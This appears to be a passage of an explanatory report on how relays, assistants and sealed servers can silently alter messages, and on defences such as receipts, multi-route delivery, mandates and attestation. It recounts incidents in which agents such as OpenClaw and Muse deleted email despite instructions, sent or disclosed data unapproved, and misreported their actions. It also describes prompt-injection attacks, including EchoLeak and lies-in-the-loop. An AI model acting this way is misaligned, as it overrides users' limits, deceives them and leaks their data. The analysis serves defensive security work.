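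The receipts prove who changed the text, but Guan says AEX does not show that a rewrite is correct, reasonable or minimal. If the translator changed 4,000 euros to 4,900, it would still sign a receipt for that answer, and every check would succeed. Bob may have only the hash of the English answer, in which case he can't compare it with the translation himself. Checking whether a permitted rewrite preserves the meaning requires other methods.

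A receipt is still useful after an error has caused harm. If the provider kept the English text, anyone could confirm that it matches the signed hash and see that the error arose in translation. Without receipts, the provider and the translator could blame each other. So far, Guan has tested AEX only in a prototype on local machines, and providers as well as relays would need to cooperate for it to work.

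### Sending copies over several routes

Relays also stand between AI agents that work together, for example when Alice's agent sends her order to Bob's. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) manipulated the messages that one agent in a group received. Without any change to the agents themselves, the group failed or did what the attacker wanted in more than 40% of cases in every setting, and in more than 70% in most settings. The attack was least successful when it had to change the answer to a multiple-choice question, where the other agents could recognize the new answer as wrong.

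*MIRROR* proposes a defense that needs no keys. The sending agent transmits the same message through several relays, and the receiving agent accepts the version that a majority of them deliver. The idea is much older than language models. Danny Dolev and colleagues studied the general problem in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* (1993). If up to *t* routes may be corrupt, and sender and recipient share no secret, the recipient can be sure of recovering the message only if the number of separate routes *k* satisfies

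*k* ≥ 2*t* + 1

With three routes, *t* = 1. Suppose Alice's agent sends a copy of "Pay 4,000 euros" through each of relays A, B and C, and C changes the amount to 4,900. Bob's agent receives 4,000 twice and 4,900 once, so it accepts 4,000. With only two routes, it would receive one of each and could tell that something was wrong, but not which amount to pay. If two of the three relays changed the amount to 4,900, Bob's agent would accept 4,900.

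*MIRROR* saves bandwidth by sending the full message over *t* + 1 routes and only a hash over the other *t*. In the example, A and B could carry the full message and C the hash. The hash has no key, so the protection depends entirely on the honest majority. Relays that delay or drop messages can't block delivery as long as fewer than half of the relays are dishonest or broken.

In tests with five routes, attacks never succeeded when the attacker controlled fewer than half of them, and always succeeded when the attacker controlled more. The researchers point out that this follows from the design and mainly confirms that their software works. For comparison, they asked a language model to judge whether messages looked manipulated. The model stopped most attacks, but it blocked up to 44.2% of honest messages in some settings, and in another test it used 35 times as many tokens.

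Everything therefore depends on whether the routes fail independently. Suppose each of three relays has a 2% chance of being dishonest, roughly the rate Liu and colleagues found. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least two are dishonest is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%, far below the 2% risk with a single relay. But if A and B both send their traffic through the same hidden aggregator, and it has a 2% chance of being dishonest, that company alone controls a majority. The risk is then back at 2% or more, and the third route has achieved nothing.

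*MIRROR* addresses this by grouping routes that could fail together and requiring each group to hold less than half of all the routes. Five routes can survive the failure of any one company if they are split two, two and one among three companies, but not if they all go through the same one. The rule is easy to apply if Alice and Bob know who depends on whom, but this is hard to find out in the market for AI relays. Resellers hide their suppliers, and two open-source programs dominate the free routers that Liu and colleagues tested.

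Otherwise unrelated companies may also run the same software. Fu and colleagues mention that in March 2026 someone published credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM, the most widely used open-source router. Three unrelated operators who installed the same malicious version would have failed together. The experiments with *MIRROR* do not help estimate such risks, because all the test routes shared one underlying service. The researchers call the independence of real providers an open question.

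Using multiple routes also reduces privacy, because every relay that carries the full text can read it. The three-route example exposes Alice's order to two companies instead of one. Dolev and colleagues showed that if messages travel in only one direction, also keeping the message secret from the corrupt routes takes 3*t* + 1 routes, or four for *t* = 1. Instead of sending a copy on each route, the sender has to split the message so that the corrupt routes can't learn it from their pieces.

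*MIRROR* prefers several routes to signatures because AI agents would have to store and replace private keys, and might leak them. That may be reasonable for two loosely connected agents, but it is less attractive for Bob's connection to a model provider. Asking the model three times wouldn't work, since it may word each answer differently. The provider would have to send one finished answer over all three routes, and a provider willing to do that could more easily sign it. If the answer is signed, one honest route is enough to deliver it, and the other routes can't make Bob's agent accept a false answer even if they are all corrupt.

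Neither method helps if the assistant that writes Alice's order changes it before it leaves her device.

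## Assistants that hold the keys

Suppose Alice dictates her payment order to an assistant on her phone, and the assistant leaves the inspection out of the message it sends from her account. Encryption, signatures and matching safety numbers don't reveal the change, because the assistant makes it before her phone encrypts or signs the message.

### Why a valid signature doesn't help

The argument has three premises:

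1. A valid signature or ciphertext shows only that someone or something used a particular key on particular bytes.
2. Whoever can use a key unchecked can approve any bytes with it.
3. An assistant with Alice's account or keys can use them unchecked.

It follows that Bob can't tell from the cryptography whether Alice or her assistant chose the words.

The claim about signatures is true because of how verification works. Bob's software takes Alice's public key *pk*, the message *m* and the signature σ, and computes

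Ver(*pk*, *m*, σ) = 1 or 0

This calculation doesn't depend on who composed *m*. The standard security definition for signatures doesn't help either. Under it, an attacker may request signatures on any messages it likes, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message it never requested. A good scheme makes winning infeasible, but the assistant can request a signature on the shortened order, and by this definition the result is genuine.

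Many phones keep keys in a chip that never releases them, so the assistant can't copy Alice's key and go on signing after she removes the assistant. But while it is installed and can operate her messaging app, it can have the app use the key.

Whether an assistant has that much power depends on the product. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, called dots, can sign in to websites through a password manager. OpenAI also has a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and send texts in Apple's Messages app on a Mac. According to Fortune (2026), the plugin needs several system permissions, including full access to the disk. These assistants don't have to handle a cryptographic key, because they operate an account or app that does.

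The argument depends most on the word "unchecked". It fails if something outside the assistant's control checks each message before the key is used to approve it.

### Confirmation on a separate display

In *WYSIWYS?* (1998), the cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen discussed a goal known as "what you see is what you sign". Alice reads the message on a display that the assistant can't control, and only her approval there releases the key.

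Banks in the European Union already do something similar. For most online payments, EU rules require the bank to show the customer the amount and the payee, and to issue an authentication code that is valid only for that combination. In a simple version, the code is

code = MAC(*K*, payee ∥ amount)

where *K* is a key that Alice's device shares with the bank. If an assistant on her laptop enters 4,900 euros, her phone shows 4,900 euros before she approves. If the assistant changes the amount afterwards, the code no longer fits.

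OpenAI takes a related approach in ChatGPT Wallet, which pays for purchases that a dot has found. According to OpenAI's *Note de lansare* (2026), the Romanian edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent never sees the real card number. The total is a check on the agent only if it comes directly from the merchant's checkout rather than from the agent.

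The most serious weakness of approval prompts is that the assistant may write them. If Alice's phone shows "Send Bob the payment order you dictated?", she will say yes whatever the order contains. The security company Checkmarx demonstrated a version of this problem in *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-in-the-Loop* (2025). Text planted by an outsider caused a coding agent to present a harmful command in an approval request that looked harmless. The remedy is for the app to build the prompt from the exact text and recipient, without using the assistant's description of them.

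A display can also fail because it shows too little. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to sign the transfer, and they used hardware keys. But the attackers had tampered with the web page that prepared the transfer, so it showed a routine transaction, and the hardware keys did not display the real one in a form that people could easily check. The signers approved the real transaction with valid signatures. Safe, the company behind the web page, then rebuilt its systems and replaced its credentials. No AI model took part in the theft, but an assistant that prepares a document for signature could mislead signers in the same way.

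Some approval rules are only instructions, which the model can disregard. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to ask for permission before doing anything with her email. It deleted messages anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A separate program that withholds access until Yue approves would not depend on the model following instructions.

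Even separate programs have faults. The Messages plugin normally asks the user to approve each message and its recipients, but PhoneArena reported at launch that OpenAI had admitted to a defect, not yet fixed, that let certain tasks send messages without asking for approval. Users can also turn approval off for a conversation by choosing "Always allow sending to this chat". OpenAI warns that this removes the final review before a message goes out (iClarified, 2026).

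None of these repairs solves the problem in Alice's example. A perfect display would show her "Pay 4,000 euros on 3 March", exactly as Bob will receive it. To catch the error, she has to notice that a clause she dictated is missing from a sentence that otherwise looks right. It would help if the app kept its own record of what she dictated and showed it next to the draft, but people who approve dozens of messages a day may still not read either one.

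### A separate key for the assistant

Another option is to give the assistant its own key. Bob's app would then mark some messages "from Alice" and others "from Alice's assistant", and Bob could accept payment orders only from Alice herself. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, develops this idea for online services. An agent presents a credential that shows which agent it is, whom it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do.

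This makes the assistant's words distinguishable from Alice's only if the assistant can't also use her key. If it can click "Send" in her ordinary messaging app, the message arrives under her name and without the label. To prevent this, the phone's operating system would have to keep the assistant out of that app, which would also remove much of what people want from an assistant.

The label is also hard to apply when a person and the assistant both work on a message. Suppose Alice types the order, the assistant polishes it and she presses "Send". A label that names only one of them hides either the assistant's edits or Alice's approval. If nearly every message carries the assistant's label, Bob will soon ignore it.

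The Messages plugin gives Bob no label, so he doesn't even learn that a model was involved. One critic told Fortune that the people he texts "will never know that I have a third party inside that application".

### Less power for the assistant

Alice can also choose not to let the assistant send messages. *Agentic Email* (2026) describes one person's setup, in which the agent can read email but can't change it or connect to the internet. The agent writes its replies to a text file, which a person reviews. The file is plain text because a formatted email can contain instructions that the reader doesn't see.

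The essay's case for this is based on the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for three things that make an agent especially dangerous in combination: content from strangers, access to sensitive information and a way to communicate with the outside world. The arrangement removes the third, but according to the essay, this makes the agent far less capable and still leaves some risk.

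A considerable risk of silent alteration remains even when the agent cannot send anything. If Alice copies a draft that lacks the condition, Bob gets the wrong order. With only permission to read, the agent can also mislead Alice about her incoming mail. If Bob writes "The inspection failed" and the agent's summary leaves this out, Alice may let the payment go ahead.

Alice might instead split the authority to pay, so that her key alone isn't enough. In a *threshold* scheme, *n* people or devices each hold part of the power to sign, and a signature needs at least *t* of them. With *t* = 2 and *n* = 3, an assistant that controls only Alice's part can't approve a payment. The protection depends on the approvers checking the order independently. If Alice and her accountant both read the same assistant's summary, one omission can mislead both. Bybit had the same weakness, because its signers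 all relied on one altered web page.

### Signed payment mandates

A *mandate* is a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may do. Suppose Alice signs a mandate *M* that names the payee, an upper limit and a range of dates. Bob's payment software then accepts a payment *p* only if

Ver(*pk*, *M*, σ) = 1, payee(*p*) = payee(*M*), amount(*p*) ≤ limit(*M*) and date(*p*) is within the dates in *M*

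With a limit of 4,000 euros, the software rejects a payment of 4,900, however the assistant words its message.

The best-known design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organizations. Its first version used one kind of mandate for purchases the user approved on the spot. The merchant signed the exact items and price, and the user then signed on their own device. For purchases the agent made while the user was away, the protocol used an *intent mandate*, in which the user signed conditions in advance, such as which merchants the agent could use and when the permission expired.

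Mandates work well for amounts and names, which software can compare. The inspection condition is harder to enforce because the mandate needs a field for it, and the payment software needs trustworthy evidence of the result, such as a statement signed by the inspector. If the field is missing, software that checks everything else will accept a payment for a building that failed inspection.

Someone also has to turn Alice's sentence into a mandate. In AP2's first version, the shopping agent wrote the plain-language description of what the user wanted, and the user confirmed it. As with approval prompts, if the agent left out the inspection and Alice didn't notice, her signature would authorize the payment she wanted to prevent. A mandate still helps, because Alice has to check it only once and it limits the damage from every later mistake. But an assistant can also act badly within the limits,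 for example by buying a poor product at an allowed price.

### What current assistants do without asking

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 and opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. Each dot works continuously on its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, was more restrictive, and its safety documentation listed a "Watch Mode" as a requirement on high-risk websites such as email. Constant supervision would defeat the purpose of an agent that works while its user is asleep.

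Anthropic's Claude has been able to send Gmail messages since August 2026. Schoon points out in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* that a reply can go out "sight-unseen". According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude normally asks before it sends, answers or forwards an email. In the optional Auto mode, it can do so without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". A polite payment order to a regular contact may not look risky, even if a condition on the payment is missing.

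AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) records that Instinct, an assistant from Spear Street Technology, sent an email from the account of Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of an investment firm, without checking with her first. The email was innocuous, but Stanton no longer trusted the assistant and disconnected it from her email. Spear Street later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

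The largest collection of mishaps concerns Meta's agent Muse, which people have downloaded more than 10 million times since September. The Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reviews more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Muse told one employee the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it. It reminded another to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she had never connected Signal to it.

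Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to reproduce the Signal case. On an Android phone, Muse read the text through its access to notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and tools intended for people with disabilities. The device had already decrypted the messages for display, so Muse could read them without breaking Signal's encryption. A Meta employee had found that Muse had access to Android notifications by default.

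Meta called the cases "isolated incidents". It said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. It also said that the model had invented many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts, and that Meta had already addressed this problem. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were real. Сизов (2026) reports in *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* that Meta also told TechCrunch its employees use different versions of Muse from the public. This may explain some of the posts, but the joint tests suggested that the Signal problem could affect other people too.

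Shelton reports in *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* that a man asked Muse to sell a keyboard online. Muse agreed to a bad price, gave the buyer the man's home address and didn't tell the man that the buyer had come to collect the keyboard.

These incidents involve several different failures:

| Case | What went wrong | Was it silent alteration? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse and Signal | The agent read messages that the user had not meant to share | No, the text stayed the same |
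| Instinct and Stanton's email | The agent sent a message that the user had not approved | No, there was no original message to change |
| Muse and the keyboard | The agent had permission to negotiate but agreed to terms the seller did not want | No, but the buyer could not tell |
| Muse and the bank balances | The agent told its user something invented, or something about another person | Close to it, but the text was not a message from anyone |
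| Alice's missing condition | The agent sends a different message from the one the user asked for | Yes |

Only the last case is hypothetical. The lack of a real example is weak evidence that such alterations are rare, because they are harder to notice than the other failures. An email that Stanton never asked for stands out in her list of sent messages. Alice expects to see her order in her list, so she would have to reread it to discover the change, and Bob has no original to compare it with.

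Asking the assistant what it did is not a dependable check either. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Muse also gave the writer a false account of what it was doing. Opening the sent message in the messaging app, rather than through the assistant, gives better evidence.

### EchoLeak: an outsider acts through the assistant

An assistant with Alice's access may also follow an outsider's instructions. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's emails and documents. An outsider could exploit it by sending the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email as background material and follow those instructions. Confidential text could then leave the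 company inside a web address that the employee's browser loaded without the employee clicking on anything.

Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025) how several defenses failed one after another. A filter meant to catch planted instructions missed them, and another meant to remove outside links let one through. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating trusted from untrusted text in the model's input and restricting what a model can do with information based on where its input came from.

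EchoLeak broke confidentiality but altered no message. The outsider didn't need the employee's password or keys, because Copilot already had the employee's access and used it on the outsider's instructions. Computer scientists call such a program a *confused deputy*, Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority. If an assistant can also send messages, the same kind of failure can produce a payment order in Alice's name with a valid signature.

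Company chatbots have already sent mail on behalf of outsiders. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, summarizes tests by the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire, who earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting such flaws. Some chatbots could email a customer a transcript of the conversation but did not properly check who was asking, so De Ceukelaire got them to send deceptive emails to other people from the company's own address. A DKIM signature does not prevent this, because the company's mail system did send the message. The chatbot needs a separate check on each action it can take, including who requested it and who will receive the result.

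Models have become better at resisting planted instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when an attacker addressed the model directly, but higher ones when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. An assistant that reads Alice's mail is exposed to the second kind of attack. OpenAI advises users to connect only the apps a task requires and to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." A narrow request reduces the risk, but Alice still has to let the assistant read a stranger's email if she wants it to reply.

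### Is an assistant compatible with end-to-end encryption?

The messages that Muse read on Signal had been end-to-end encrypted all the way to the phone. Researchers disagree about whether a service can still claim that protection if an assistant reads the messages at the end. Knodel and colleagues make four recommendations:

- **Training:** Nobody should use encrypted messages to train a model that other people share.
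- **Processing:** The model should run on the user's device whenever possible. If it runs elsewhere, no third party may be able to see or use the content, and the system may use it only to fulfill that user's requests.
- **Disclosure:** A provider should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses the content by default.
- **Consent:** Assistants should generally be off until the user turns them on.

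The rule about third parties covers anything derived from a message as well as the message itself. Even sending a server only the fact that Alice's text mentioned a payment would violate it. The recommendations come from a broader worry that if assistants routinely send messages elsewhere, encryption could change from something people can assume into a feature that services give up for convenience.

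The cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the paper but did not accept all its conclusions. In Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, Green describes a narrower guarantee. Encryption keeps the text from everyone except the participants' devices and anyone with whom the participants or their devices choose to share it, but it doesn't cover what happens after delivery. On this view, Alice's assistant, like a screenshot, doesn't break end-to-end encryption.

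But Green distinguishes this technical guarantee from the promise a company makes to its users. If a company says it can't read people's messages, and their phones then upload the decrypted text to its servers, the encryption still works, but the promise is misleading. The same can happen in a group chat if one member turns on an assistant that uploads everyone's messages. The disagreement is mostly about what the term should cover. Both sides want companies to tell users what happens to their messages.

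The companies argue that users are in control. According to Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, OpenAI says that its Messages plugin reads texts only in response to specific requests, and by default processes and stores them on the user's computer. Meta points to the permissions that Muse users grant. These arguments are strongest for the person who installs the assistant. Bob's messages are in the conversation too, but he never gave permission. Alice's permission also means little if she doesn't know what it covers, as the employee with the Signal reminder evidently did not.

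This debate does not resolve the problem of silent alteration, because a model that runs entirely on Alice's phone, with her consent, can satisfy all four recommendations and still drop the inspection from her order.

Green asks, "Who does your AI agent actually work for?" He is mainly concerned that governments might demand the right to question an agent that knows everything about its user. Running the model locally would not help against such a demand, because the risk depends on who may give the agent instructions. It would not prevent alteration either, because an operator's hidden instructions or a stranger's email can change what the agent writes wherever the model runs.

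Location still matters because an assistant often has to send the text to a server, since most phones can't run the most capable models. Green considers sealed server hardware, such as Apple's, much better than an ordinary server but "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption". Alice can't see what such a server does with her order, so she needs some evidence of which program is running on it.

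## Attested hardware: proof of which program ran

A server can supply this evidence if its processor has a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a sealed area where the server's owner cannot read or change a running program's memory. In *remote attestation*, the processor signs a statement identifying the program loaded there, and Alice's phone checks the statement before sending any text. WhatsApp and Apple both use this method for AI features too demanding for a phone. Attestation can show that an approved program handled Alice's order, but that program can still leave out the inspection.

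### How attestation works

Suppose Alice wants a model on a server to shorten her payment order. Before her phone sends the order, four things happen:

1. The processor sets aside memory for the program, encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip, and blocks the server's other software from reading or changing it.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded. This hash is the *measurement*, *m*.
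3. Alice's phone sends a fresh random number, *n*. The sealed program creates a new key pair with the public key *pk*, and the processor signs a report with a private key specific to that chip.
4. The phone checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the report contains *n* and matches the key used for the connection, and that *m* is on a published list of approved programs. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

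The report in step 3 is

ρ = Sign(*m*, *n*, H(*pk*))

where H is a hash function. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The public key prevents a man-in-the-middle from passing on a genuine report and then substituting its own key.

If the checks succeed, the phone encrypts Alice's text so that only the sealed program can read it. The company that owns the server can then block or delay the text but can't alter it unnoticed, just like a model on the path that doesn't have the keys.

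The measurement is only a hash of the program, so somebody still has to examine the program itself. This is easiest with a *reproducible build*, where anyone who compiles the published source code gets a program with the same hash.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 to summarize unread WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. It promised that nobody else, including Meta and WhatsApp, could access the messages. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a system that runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software. Fastly relays the requests so that Meta doesn't learn which user sent them. This makes it hard for Meta to direct Alice in particular to a tampered machine.

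Outsiders can inspect only part of the system. Meta releases the programs to "eligible researchers", along with lists of withdrawn software and authorized machines, while keeping the models and system prompts private. The log records hashes of the prompts, as NCC Group (2025) noted in a security assessment, so a secret replacement would leave a trace. But if Meta changed the prompt to ask for much shorter summaries, and the model began to drop conditions like Alice's, researchers would see only that the hash was new.

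The log is also simpler than those messaging services use for key transparency. It is not a Merkle tree, so users depend more on Cloudflare to maintain it honestly.

Before launch, the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the system and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four cases in which the phone could have accepted a report although the protection had failed:

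| What the check missed | What could have happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Settings loaded after the measurement | An insider at Meta could have run extra code inside the sealed area | The system restricts the settings and rejects dangerous ones |
| Tables in which the server describes its hardware | A fake device could have gained access to protected memory | The startup software verifies the tables, and tampering changes the measurement |
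| The true version of the processor's firmware | Old firmware with known flaws could have passed as new | The phone reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD |
| The age of the report | Someone who broke into one sealed area could have reused its report on a fake server | Each report includes a random value from the current connection |

Trail of Bits was mainly concerned about people reading messages, but code inside the sealed area could also change a summary. Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits considered the problems mistakes in this implementation rather than flaws in the idea of sealed hardware, but expected other companies to repeat them.

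On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses Private Processing for whole conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Previously, these conversations had reached Meta's servers in readable form. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains that the chats disappear when the user leaves and that the safety filters run inside the sealed area, where Meta can't see what they block. Meta also announced Side Chat, which will give a user private help based on an existing WhatsApp conversation. That would put the model closer to Alice and Bob's exchange, since Bob might ask it what Alice had told him to pay.

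In September, Meta extended Private Processing to its AI glasses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*).

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that its devices can't handle themselves. According to Willison's (2024) summary, Apple aimed to prevent private data from leaking even to its own engineers with administrator access repairing an outage. Apple also promised that the servers would keep no data after a request, that nobody could single out a particular user for attack, and that outside researchers could verify these claims.

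At first, the system ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud, with processors from Intel, graphics chips from NVIDIA and a security chip from Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the promises remain the same and that Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. For parts that could leak user data if tampered with, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to fake it. Apple also keeps a public-style ledger of the Google hardware. It can add entries to the ledger but can't remove them unnoticed.

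Apple lets more people inspect its programs than Meta does. It publishes all of them and says it will give researchers access to live Google machines in a special research mode. However, it introduced the Google version gradually and said the full protections would arrive in stages during the summer preview.

### Sealing a relay

Relays between AI agents and model providers can normally rewrite whatever they forward, and the same hardware can help prevent this. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sealed relay called AEGIS. Only the code that carries the text runs in the sealed area. Logins, billing and the choice of account stay outside, where the operator can manage them but can't see the text.

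A small program on Bob's computer checks the attestation report before it releases his request. The sealed code then sends the request to the provider and returns the answer, changing neither. Its list of permitted destinations is part of the measured program, so the relay's operator can't redirect the text to its own server. If the provider returns an instruction to pay 4,000 euros, the operator can't change the amount to 4,900.

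Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of attack, including altered tool calls and theft of passwords. All four worked on an ordinary relay, and AEGIS blocked all four. The delay was small:

- For a short request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay code without sealed hardware added 3.7, so the sealing itself cost about 2.
- For a request of one megabyte, the added delay was 52 milliseconds, and for four megabytes it was 183.
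- Setting up a connection took another 12 milliseconds.

The code that handles the text is 851 lines long, short enough that Bob could have someone read it. In a trial, the researchers planted ten faults in it and asked two AI coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The trial was small, and a skilled author might hide a fault better than the researchers did.

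Unlike signatures on tool calls, a sealed relay doesn't need the provider's cooperation, and it protects prose such as "The inspection passed" as well as the payment instruction. But Bob has to trust the hardware, and the relay's operator has to agree to install it. A dishonest operator won't, so AEGIS helps only if Bob refuses to use relays without it.

With AEGIS, the operator can still see the size and timing of messages, and might guess some of the text from them. Xie and colleagues also assume that the provider and the model are honest. If the model itself returns 4,900 euros, AEGIS will deliver that amount unchanged.

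### This program, this model, this meaning

Suppose Alice sends "Pay 4,000 euros on 3 March, but only if the inspection passes" to a sealed summarizer. It returns "Pay 4,000 euros on 3 March," and all the checks succeed. Three claims might seem to follow.

Attestation directly supports the claim that a particular program ran, because the measurement identifies the program. Alice knows that the server's owner didn't swap in a different program or edit the summary on its way out.

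Attestation can also support the claim that **a particular model ran**, but only if the measured program checks the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior. Private Processing compares each model with the log before loading it. Alice's phone checks the machine that receives her request, and that machine checks the one that runs the model.

Other services omit this step. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar examined a commercial route offered by the AI service Venice and found that the attestation covered neither the model's weights nor the software running it. The operator could therefore have used a cheaper model without changing the attestation report.

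Attestation gives no evidence that the summary is faithful. The processor signs the report ρ before Alice's phone sends the order, so ρ would be identical whether the model kept the inspection or dropped it. Signing the summary afterwards would prove that the sealed program produced it, but not that it preserved her meaning.

Attestation could still make test results more useful. Suppose researchers found that a certain model, with a certain prompt, dropped a condition from one payment order in 200. If the measurement covered the model and the prompt, Alice would know that this figure applied to the system she was using, but not whether the system had dropped a condition from her own order.

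The prompt matters because it can change whose interests the model serves. Green, in *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), expects private processing to protect users from the company that runs the servers, but argues that this company is only a small part of the danger. Green says the difference between a helpful agent, an advertising bot and a government spy is "mainly to do" with the model's instructions and perhaps some extra training. A sealed server would run any of the three and produce a valid report.

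### Can the hardware be trusted?

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs the report. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys, including attestation keys, by observing the traffic between its processor and memory. With an attestation key, an attacker could produce a valid report for a program that never ran in a sealed area, and that program could alter text as well as read it.

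Software updates can't fully repair this, and Trail of Bits notes that AMD's design does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks. Meta's main remedy is to publish which processors it has authorized, so a key taken from a chip bought elsewhere should be useless. It also relies on guards and locks at its data centers. These measures work well against outsiders but less well against Meta, which controls the buildings and decides which processors to authorize.

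In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg raises this concern and considers the promises of confidential computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. The alternative dkg proposes is to run the model on the user's own device. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, also find AI features less worrying when they run entirely on the device.

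Meta's partial answer is that Fastly hides who is asking, which makes it hard for Meta to attack Alice alone. Meta would have to tamper with machines that serve many people, which increases the risk of discovery. This protection depends on Meta and Fastly not cooperating against users, a remaining risk that NCC Group pointed out.

Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer even if the operator is honest. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that sealed hardware separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. Alice no longer has to take Meta's word about its software, but she has to trust that AMD designed the chip well and guards its signing keys.

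For this reason, Knodel and colleagues do not consider sealed hardware equal to strict end-to-end encryption. Encryption can guarantee mathematically that outsiders learn nothing about a message's content, whereas the protection from sealed hardware depends on a physical device in someone else's building.

Christakis and Swire accept the difference but call Private Processing the closest available equivalent for a service that must compute on a server. Meta concedes something similar in its white paper, which presents the system as an option when end-to-end encryption is impossible and the phone is too weak to do the computing itself. Alice's practical alternative is often an ordinary server, whose operator can read and alter everything without touching the hardware.

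### Proving the computation instead

Cryptography offers a way to check which model ran without trusting a chip. In a *proof of inference*, the provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights *w*, which fixes them without revealing them. For an input *x* and an answer *y*, it then supplies a short proof that

*y* = *f*(*w*, *x*)

where *f* is the model's computation. Bob's software can check the proof without running the model. If the provider used other weights or edited the answer afterwards, it could not feasibly produce a valid proof.

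The obstacle is cost. Pogorelec reports that with FlashProve, Anthropic's open-source prototype, a proved answer costs 70 to 95 times as much as an ordinary one. Bob might pay that to settle a dispute over a large invoice, but he is unlikely to pay it for every message.

Sealed hardware is meant to hide Alice's order from the provider, but a proof of inference doesn't hide it. Like attestation, the proof also doesn't show whether the model preserved the order's meaning. If the model dropped the inspection, the provider could still produce a valid proof that the output came from the model.

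### The model as a trusted third party

Some tasks need an intermediary that reads both sides' secrets. Suppose Alice has a confidential list of defects that would make her cancel the payment, and Bob has a confidential inspection report. They want to find out, without showing each other the documents, whether the report lists any of those defects. They could hire a lawyer to read both. A cryptographic technique called *secure multi-party computation* lets parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs, but it becomes impractical for a task that requires understanding long documents.

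*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable model could take the lawyer's place. For this to work, the model must keep nothing after the task, and explicit rules must control what information goes in and who receives what comes out. Both sides must also trust the model to do the task competently and honestly.

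Attested hardware can help with the first two conditions, because Alice and Bob can each check that the sealed program deletes its data and releases only a "yes" or "no". Such a short answer also limits how much of either document can leak.

The last condition is harder to meet, and the arrangement makes mistakes harder to find. If the model wrongly answers "no defects", Alice can't check the answer against Bob's report, because the report is meant to be kept from her. A human lawyer could make the same mistake, but Alice could question the lawyer or sue. She and Bob would have to test the model beforehand on documents they were both willing to share, then use attestation to confirm that the same model handled the real ones.

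## Translators, summarizers and editors: change as the task

An integrity check accepts a text *y* in place of Alice's text *x* only if *y* = *x*. It would reject every translation, summary or edit she asked for, so these tasks need a looser rule:

accept *y* if *y* ∈ *P*(*x*)

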